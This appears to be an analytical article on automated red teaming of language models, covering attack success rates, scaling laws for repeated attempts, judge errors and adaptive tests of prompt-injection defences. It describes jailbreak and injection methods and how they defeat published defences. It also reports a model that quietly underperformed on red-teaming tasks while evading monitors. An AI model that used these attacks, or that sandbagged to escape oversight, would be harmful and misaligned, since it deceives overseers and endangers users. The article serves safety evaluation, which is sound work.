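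Automated search can also find attacks that people would not, although people designed the search. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people often miss the unnatural but effective inputs that gradient methods find. For example, few people would think of typing a string of apparently random tokens.

### What a judge can reward

Automated attackers can discover new strategies, despite the common objection that they can't discover new kinds of failure because a judge can reward only failures that someone has told it to recognise. For example, a judge that checks whether an agent leaked a file needs no description of fake reasoning to reward an attack that uses it.

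For new kinds of failure, the objection is much stronger. Suppose an attacker tries to get the homework assistant to write a complete essay. The assistant refuses but mentions another pupil's mark while explaining why. A judge that looks only for essays scores the attempt as zero, and the search moves on to other prompts. The attacker has caused a privacy failure, but nobody will know unless someone reads the transcript. GPT-Red faced a similar limit in training, because its designers supplied the goals and the rules for judging whether they were met.

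A judge with broader instructions, like those that open-ended auditors use, can catch some of these cases. But its verdicts still depend on what it classifies as troubling, and it will probably raise more false alarms.

Unexpected successes can also result from errors by the judge, as when OpenAI's attacker earned a reward by asking for a reply in Chinese. Rewarding surprising results more heavily would encourage such exploits along with real discoveries.

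People must therefore still decide which surprises matter. In a paper on OpenAI's use of outside testers, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) list discovering new risks and creating new safety measurements among the benefits of red teaming. Once people recognise a new failure, they can describe it to a judge, and an automated attacker can search for more examples. In the homework case, someone who noticed the leaked mark could add a check for other pupils' data and run the search again.

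## What an attack success rate measures and how it scales

An attack success rate measures how often an attacker causes a failure that people have described to a judge. Researchers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. The argument is valid only if both rates measure the same thing, and in published comparisons they often don't.

### What the rate estimates

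Chouldechova and colleagues compare a success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years and 40% of those on the old drug do, doctors use the figures to estimate what would happen to other patients. A success rate is also an estimate, of the probability that an attack would reach a goal of the kind the tester cares about. This probability has a definite value only if the tester specifies three things:

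- The distribution of goals, D, says which harmful requests matter and how often each one comes up.
- The criterion of success, s, says which replies would count if someone could apply it without error. A judge only approximates it.
- The conditions say what the attacker knows and may do, including the number of attempts, k.

The success rate then estimates

α = P(at least one of k replies to goal g meets s), with g drawn from D.

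For the homework assistant, a rate of 20% might mean that a pupil allowed five messages gets what a teacher considers a complete essay on a fifth of the syllabus titles. The same assistant will get a different rate if the tester allows 50 messages or replaces the teacher with a program that counts words.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the two quantities must be worth comparing. For example, it makes little sense to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, however many patients take part. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate must measure its quantity accurately. This requires that the test goals represent the intended ones and that the judge's verdicts match the criterion for success. Neither requirement applies to a red team that only wants examples,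 since one transcript of a real failure proves the failure can happen.

### Comparisons that fail

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B, while GCG succeeded on 31%. For their own attack, they sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per goal, and counted the goal as reached if the most promising reply succeeded. For GCG, they sampled one reply per goal. The two rates are not comparable, because 89% is close to an ASR@392 and 31% is an ASR@1.

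Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a study by Chu and colleagues, which gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per goal but sent the unmodified requests only once. When Chouldechova's team sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with very random sampling, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that most of these methods did no better than repeating the unmodified request.

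Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a fictional-scenario attack with one that repeatedly rewrites the request. Against Vicuna, the scenario attack succeeded on 32% of goals with one reply per goal, and rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25. With a limit of five replies per goal for both, the scenario attack succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The new limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

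The study by Chu and colleagues also illustrates a failure of validity. It used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The unmodified requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94% in some categories. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in the political activities category succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the policy plainly allowed, so the high rate mostly shows that the models answered acceptable questions.

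### Retries on one goal and on many

A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded when sent once, but when each was sent 100 times, a model judge with strict instructions counted successes on 50% of them. An informal manual review put the figure at about 42%.

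*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes small random changes to a request, such as altering its capitalisation, and tries again until it succeeds or reaches an attempt limit. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unmodified requests sent once succeeded 0.6% of the time. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts each, and on 78% within 10,000.

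This growth is much slower than the formula for a single goal would suggest. If every goal had the same chance of success, 41% after 100 attempts would imply 99.5% after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues found instead that the rates for most models roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the left-hand side.

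Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. They confirmed that for each goal, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. But goals differ in difficulty. Attacks soon succeed on the easy ones, and the average failure rate then depends on goals where each attempt has a tiny chance of success.

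A simple case shows the effect. Suppose the goals' success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of goals still unreached after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. For a single goal with a 50% chance, the probability of ten failures in a row is only 0.1%. More generally, if the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unreached share falls as k^(−b). A smaller b means more very hard goals and slower progress. When the success rate is near 1, −log(ASR) almost equals the unreached share, so this is the same power law that Hughes and colleagues observed.

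Llama 3 8B was an exception because its success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had reached every goal within its budget, so no extremely hard goals slowed the rise of the average.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

A developer that wants to know what a patient attacker could achieve may not be able to run thousands of attempts per goal. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the attack success rate after 7,200 to 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models with high final rates.

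Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made predictions from only 100 attempts per goal. The obvious method is to put each goal's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. This treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, so the forecast comes out too low. Their method, SABER, instead assumes that the goals' success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It estimates the shape of the curve from the success counts on all the goals, and then predicts

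ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α,

where n is the number of attempts already made and α here is the part of the curve's shape that governs how many goals are very hard. If an attack has reached 60% of goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast is 80% after 1,000 attempts and 90% after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of distribution and also adjusts how many attempts to make on each problem, which should get more out of a limited number of attempts.

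How quickly the success rate grows with more attempts matters when choosing an attack for a test. Against GPT-4.1 Mini, a trained attacker called ADV-LLM did better than random changes to the text on the first attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of goals and ADV-LLM on 75%. A red team that chose its attack by ASR@1 would have underestimated the risk from a persistent attacker.

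Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that success follows a true power law. In experiments with up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 requests, the exponent b, which a power law holds constant, rose from about 0.1 after two variations to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli attributes this to extremely hard goals being rarer than a beta distribution implies, so that success at high budgets comes sooner than a power law fitted at low budgets would predict. The earlier forecasts fit this explanation. Hughes and colleagues' predictions were too low where final rates were high, and Feng and colleagues' were slightly too low in nine of 12 cases.

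Biroli also points out that any finite set of goals has a hardest one. Once an attack has succeeded on the others, the average failure rate depends only on that goal and falls exponentially. A sudden acceleration in success may therefore reflect the size of the test set rather than a change in the model.

For two small Qwen models, Biroli's law predicted the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2, while SABER's beta distribution was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. To fit the law, Biroli sampled 300 replies to each of 100 variations, or 30,000 replies per request, which is three times the 10,000 in the experiment it predicted. The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a developer could save money by using the law.

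All these forecasts assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which predicts rare failures in deployment from small tests, accounts for more queries but not for different kinds of queries. Biroli's law explicitly excludes attacks like PAIR, and an attacker that learns from its failures may succeed more often than a forecast based on independent attempts would predict.

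### Errors by the judge

A success rate also depends on how often the judge is wrong. If the judge recognises a share h of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the measured rate is on average

h · α + f · (1 − α),

where α is again the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail on half of the attacks and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models.

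The same error rates can reverse a ranking. The table applies them to 100 replies from each of two models. In this example, Model B is safer, with a true attack success rate of 40%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 40 |
| Real successes that the judge misses (false negatives) | 12 | 4 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes (false positives) | 8 | 18 |
| Measured successes | 46 | 54 |

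Model B looks more vulnerable although it is safer. Using the same judge for both models doesn't prevent this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified a safe style of reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models.

Researchers have measured judges' errors by comparing the judges' verdicts with people's. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used 596 labelled replies to test three general chat models and a classifier trained for the task. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that one judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. In Biroli's study, people who didn't know the judges' verdicts audited 500 replies.

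| Judge | Flagged replies that were harmless | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*) | 16.5% | 2.6% |
| Three chat models (same test) | 6% to 19% | 35% to 94% |
| StrongREJECT (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | 78% | not measured |
| Granite Guardian (Biroli) | 86% | not measured |
| HarmBench classifier (Biroli) | 21% | not measured |

The figure for StrongREJECT comes from the paper's counts of 5,205 harmless and 1,437 harmful replies. The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports the lowest harm scores as the most common, which supports the counts.

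Most of Granite Guardian's flags were wrong, partly because harmful replies were rare. If 1% of replies are harmful and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, only about 15% of its flags are right. The judges also missed harmful replies. People who checked replies that both of Biroli's judges had passed found 3% of them harmful. If the checked replies were representative, the judges missed more harmful replies than they caught, because they passed more than 20 times as many replies as they flagged.

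False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with 100 replies per request, a check for stock refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, twice the strict judge's figure. Some of the replies it counted as successes were incoherent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N attacks benefited disproportionately from such errors. Attackers trained on a judge's score can learn to exploit its errors.

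Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand and removed the false successes. Because the search had already stopped at each false success, it could not go on to find a real one, so the final rates for some models were probably too low.

The effect of the judging method also depends on the type of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with three judging methods. An attack that translated requests into less common languages had the highest success rate under the refusal-phrase check (96.0%) and the lowest under the strict judge (2.7%). Of the 50 Vicuna replies to this attack that they examined, 31 merely translated the request back into English. The third method, a trained classifier, was not always more lenient or less lenient than the strict judge. It rated the translation attack at 62.7%, but it rated the fictional-scenario attack at zero, compared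 with 37.3% under the strict judge.

A judge may perform differently on different sets of replies. When Chao and colleagues tested Llama Guard for PAIR, it erred mostly by missing successful attacks. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, it instead marked many harmless answers as unsafe. Two newer judges in that test gave success rates about 30% apart on two of the target models.

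One way to correct for a judge's false positives is to have people check a sample of the flagged replies, then multiply the success rate by the share they find harmful. If the measured success rate is 60% and a quarter of the flagged replies are harmful, the corrected rate is 15%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects its rates this way and also recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal. The corrected rate can be too low when a goal has several flagged replies, because the attack succeeds if any one of them is harmful. The correction also doesn't account for successes the judge missed, so people need to check some of the unflagged replies too.

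### The capability gap

Success also depends on how capable the attacker and target are. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 target models. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, then ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion-based attack on 50 HarmBench goals, with up to 25 attempts per goal. For each pair, they kept the success rate of the best attack.

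An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its capability, measured by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering, which may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. However, stronger models do better in nearly every subject, so the correlations aren't enough to establish this.

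To model success against a particular target, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)),

and fitted a straight line, logit(ASR) = kδ + b. Plotted as a success rate, the line becomes a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Success is high when the attacker is much more capable than the target, falls steeply as the target overtakes it, and then levels off near zero. The median k was 1.73, so raising the gap by 1 multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models also predicted success against newer closed models reasonably well.

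Panfilov and colleagues used the median curve to forecast how well human red teamers would do. They modeled a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. If such a person succeeds half the time against an equally capable target, the curve implies a 21% success rate against a target that scores 95%, and 1.5% against one that scores 99%. They concluded that attackers of fixed ability, including people, will probably become ineffective as models improve.

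This forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. It assumes that the four automated attacks represent what human attackers do, although none took part in the experiment. It also relies on small differences near the top of a benchmark. Going from 95% to 99% widens the gap by 1.65, as much as going from 50% to 84%, but some of those last few points may reflect badly written questions.

The benchmark is also only a proxy for resistance to attack. Four early Llama models (three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) were much harder to jailbreak than their benchmark scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the forecast. They suggest that Llama 2 refused too readily and that Llama 3 8B had been trained on attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend, so the unusual resistance seems to have come from decisions about safety training rather than from capability.

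### The forecast against results from 2026

Evidence from 2026 supports the forecast for some developers' models but not for others'. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models for FAR.AI, a research organisation. They assembled attacks from 67 known techniques and did not adapt them to the target's replies, so the attacker was about as fixed as possible. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

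| Target | Universal attacks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal attacks among 500 chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Capability is unlikely to explain such a sharp divide between flagship models of the same period. Timm and colleagues attribute it to safeguards, such as separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Random search also found more universal attacks against Grok 4.5 than against its predecessor, Grok 4.3, although Grok 4.5 had none in biology, where experts had found ten against the older model. Human skill still made a large difference against the two weaker targets. The zeros for the other two are consistent with the forecast, but they cover only fixed attacks, and a finite number of failed attempts can't rule out a rare success.

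Training can also make an attacker much stronger than its benchmark score suggests, which Panfilov and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation. Bullwinkel and colleagues more than doubled a small Qwen2.5 model's success rate against GPT-4.1 by training it. CoFiBreak did well against Claude Opus 4.6 after training only against the much older Llama 3.1 8B, although Panfilov and colleagues had expected trained attackers to transfer poorly to newer targets.

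Attackers also become more capable over time, because anyone can switch to a stronger open-weight model when one comes out. If a model stays in service without new safeguards, the capability gap therefore grows in the attackers' favour. The curve that predicts human red teamers will become less effective also predicts that attacks on this model will succeed more often each year.

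## Testing a model before release with automated attackers

Most attackers can study a model only after its release, when they can search for the attack that reaches the largest share of their goals against the model's defence. A pre-release test with a fixed set of old attacks measures only the share of goals reached by attacks written before that defence existed. The result is therefore only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, and it can be close to zero if the developer has already trained the model on similar attacks.

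### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attacks they expected to work best. One attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, got 32 sessions of five attempts on each example and was given the method section of the paper describing the defence. An evolutionary search was allowed 800 queries per scenario. They also used a gradient method against one defence and offered $20,000 in prizes to people who attacked several of the others.

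| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds protective instructions to the model's input | 95% or more for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Uses a separate classifier to screen inputs or outputs | 90% to 94% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
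| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check for injected instructions | 95% for MELON, over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel |

These rates come from different benchmarks and models, so they don't show which type of defence is best. The next table uses a single benchmark, with 80 prompt-injection scenarios from AgentDojo. Its fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The second column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

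| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
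| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer could have added any of the six defences, measured a success rate of 0% and wrongly credited the defence. The search succeeded in about half to three quarters of the same scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences made models no more robust. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The researchers expect that a larger budget would overcome this defence. They may be right, but a defence still has some value if attackers need a larger budget to beat it.

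The study doesn't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which an agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text. They did so because injected instructions can't change a plan that is already made, so most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. Such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

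### What an adaptive test needs

An adaptive test needs a stated budget. Half of the successful searches against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries or fewer. The median was 110 against GPT-5 Mini with the MELON defence, so a test that stopped after 50 queries would have missed most of the successes. The budget should also specify how often the attacker can restart and how much computation it can use. Nasr and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't call a defence secure if an attacker can defeat it by running a GPU cluster for a day.

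The attacker also has to be tailored to the target. Against Llama 3.3 70B defended by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of its paper and code. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a defence works, and a developer can easily give its own attacker this information.

If the model has trained on attacks, the test should include goals and environments that weren't in its training. Suppose a developer trains the homework assistant to resist pupils who ask for essays as props for the school play. A good test would also include requests for lab reports, and instructions hidden in a shared document. Randomly dividing attacks between training and testing isn't enough, because near-copies can end up in both sets.

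Google expands each newly discovered attack into many synthetic variants, then divides the synthetic data into training and validation sets (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). If variants of the same attack appear in both sets, the validation score mainly measures resistance to new wordings of attacks already in the training set. Keeping all the variants of an attack in one set would make the test harder and more informative. Gavish doesn't say how Google divides the variants.

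Finally, developers have to check that the model is still useful with the defence in place. With PIGuard, the search's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 39%, a loss few developers would accept. Google runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each change to a defence, to measure how the change affects security. Running ordinary tasks both ways would also show how much usefulness is lost.

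### The tests of Gemini and GPT-5.6

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini's resistance to attack. It covers agents that use tools to access a user's data, where instructions hidden in untrusted data could make the model mishandle the user's data or permissions. Nasr and colleagues cite the paper as an example of iterative search, so the testing goes beyond a fixed set of old attacks.

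Google also trains Gemini on synthetic data and newly discovered attack patterns. Gavish reports that this made attacks succeed less often without making the model less efficient at routine work, but gives no success rates and doesn't say whether the attacks could adapt to the retrained model. Whether they could adapt matters because the adaptive search succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, while the AgentDojo template succeeded in 30%.

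OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of material that it had not trained on.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of a set of attacks | More successful attacks | GPT-Red |
| One dataset from each domain | Tasks and scenarios | GPT-Red |
| Agentic coding | A whole domain of work | GPT-Red |
| Scenarios from a 2025 contest | Scenarios | GPT-Red, with access to GPT-5.6 |
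| Attacks from the same contest | Scenarios and attacks | People, in 2025 |

In the first test, Wallace and colleagues kept the stronger attacks out of training, whereas a random split would have put equally strong attacks in both halves. Their split tests whether training against weak attacks prepares a model for strong ones, which is closer to what happens when attackers improve after a release.

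However, all these attacks came from GPT-Red, and a strong attack may be only a better-worded version of a weak one. The test is therefore better evidence that the model resists stronger versions of familiar attacks than that it resists new strategies. Holding out the strongest attacks also prevents the model from learning from them. OpenAI could add them to the training data afterwards, but would then need new ones for the next test.

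The held-out datasets and the coding tasks partly address this weakness, since a model can't do well on them just by learning the details of the training scenarios. Wallace and colleagues ran the test on contest scenarios without the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products, so real attackers should succeed less often. Whether to release a model depends on the whole product, but testing the model separately shows how much the product relies on its other safeguards.

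GPT-Red is the only adaptive attacker in any of these tests. The human attacks came from outside OpenAI's training system, but the attackers wrote them for older models and couldn't revise them for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's evidence would be stronger if it included tests with an adaptive attacker that had played no part in training GPT-5.6.

### When the examiner also trained the model

Suppose the homework assistant has ten weaknesses, and the developer's attacker can find eight of them. The developer trains the assistant until attacks on those eight fail. The same attacker now finds nothing, just as it would if it had been able to find all ten and the developer had fixed them all. The attacker's falling success rate is evidence that the training worked on the weaknesses it could find, but not that there are no others.

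A second attacker can help estimate what the first one missed. If the attackers find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses before training, and m of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

For example, if one attacker finds eight weaknesses, the other finds five, and four are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 5 / 4 = 10. Together they have found nine, so about one remains. The formula assumes that the attackers search independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Two language models trained on similar text probably find many of the same weaknesses, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, the predecessor of the model it examined, so the two may well share blind spots. A human team or an attacker from another company would be a better second examiner.

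An attacker may also fail to use its full ability. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. If a model like this were used as the attacker, its low success rate could make an unsafe target look safe. A developer can guard against this by including targets with known weaknesses, such as an older model, and checking that the attacker still finds those weaknesses. This check detects general underperformance, but not an attacker that recognises the older targets and holds back only against the new one.

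Outside testers could be more independent, but they may not have access to the strongest attackers. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, and explains in its post on the model that this keeps the malicious capabilities it trained into GPT-Red away from hostile users. The concern is reasonable, because GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5, and someone with a copy could attack systems that still run on older models.

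Withholding GPT-Red also prevents outsiders from reproducing OpenAI's results or using the attacker to test other companies' models. OpenAI could address some of this without releasing the weights, for example by letting approved testers submit targets and read the full transcripts. Testers would still depend on OpenAI to run the attacker properly, but they could check the judge's decisions themselves.

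An outside test is also much more informative when testers have greater access to the target, even if they have to supply their own attacker. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, internal policy guidance and helpful-only versions of its models. With a helpful-only model behind the safeguards, a tester can find out whether the safeguards alone would stop a harmful answer. The ordinary model might refuse the request itself, which could hide a gap in the safeguards.

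### What zero successes show

Suppose a model resists 1,000 independent attacks. If each attack had probability p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 1,000, the limit is about 0.3%. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't exclude a rate just below 0.3%. At 0.3%, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and would succeed about 3,000 times in a million.

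The limit holds only for attacks from the same distribution as those in the test. It gives no information about an attacker that uses a different strategy, or about people who adapt their attacks to the model after release. Two other problems can make the limit too low even for attacks like those in the test:

- The attacks may not be independent. If the 1,000 attacks consist of 20 ideas with 50 near-copies of each, and copies of the same idea always succeed or fail together, the test has only 20 independent results. The limit is then about 14%.
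- The judge may miss successes. If it recognises only 60% of them, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.5%.

Attempts within an adaptive search aren't independent either, because each one builds on earlier results, so it makes sense to count the whole search as one trial. If testers ran one search in each of 80 randomly chosen scenarios and the model resisted them all, the upper limit on the search's success rate would be 3.7%, even if every search made 800 queries. The extra queries make each search a harder test, but they don't add independent results.

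Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A failed attack justifies more confidence in the defense if more effort went into it and if the same attacker succeeded against comparable models.

### The division of work with human testers

People still decide which harms to test for. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) points out that risks such as misinformation and bias depend heavily on local norms and social context. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance brings in universities, researchers and regional experts to help identify emerging risks.

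People also have to check the automated judges. In the contest for human attackers run by Nasr and colleagues, the automatic scoring sometimes failed, so human judges ruled on appeals. Without such checks, a developer might spend time fixing failures that never happened, or release a model with real failures that the automated judge missed.

Human attackers are still useful. They may add most in testing multi-turn attacks, images and jailbreaks, because GPT-Red has had less training on these than on other prompt injections. OpenAI also sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that people have found and asks it to look for variations. Google keeps a single catalogue of findings from its human and automated red teams, outside researchers who receive rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, and public disclosures, so one person's discovery can become the starting point for thousands of automated tests.

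Open competitions bring in people a developer might never have hired. The security company Gray Swan launched its largest competition in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week. The rules required a person to supervise every AI agent in the tests and barred anyone who ignored an agent's misbehaviour. Gray Swan also runs private contests in which vetted participants, under non-disclosure agreements, sometimes attack models without guardrails.

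Developers can learn a lot from the successful attacks in a competition, but the success rates can be misleading when used to compare defences. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.8% when PromptGuard protected it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The difference more likely reflects who took part in each challenge and how many times they resubmitted an attack that worked.

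The case for more automation is strong where the work consists of many attempts. Automated attackers are faster and cheaper than people and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, can spare them from repeatedly reading distressing material. Skilled human attackers may also be getting harder to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack frontier models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Fredrikson, who has a commercial interest in keeping contests going, also thinks that an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

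Zhang and colleagues argue against full automation partly by comparing red teaming with content moderation. Automated moderation systems removed pictures of women breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Wrongly flagged posts could also add to moderators' work. The researchers fear that automating red teaming in the same way would weaken testers' expertise and control over their work.

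Zhang and colleagues describe scalable methods as relying on broad, predefined strategies. That description is now out of date, because newer attackers such as GPT-Red adapt to each target. The paper's concern about expertise holds up better. If people only review transcripts that a model has selected, they get less practice at attacking systems themselves and may become worse at noticing what the model missed.

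To measure how much human attackers still contribute, a developer could give people and automated attackers the same access to the model before each release, have them work separately, and record the serious failures that only one group found. If, over several releases, people found no serious failures that the automated attackers missed, the developer would have good reason to move some people from writing attacks to choosing harms and checking judges. The comparison would have to include open-ended testing, because a test with fixed goals gives people no credit for finding unlisted harms.
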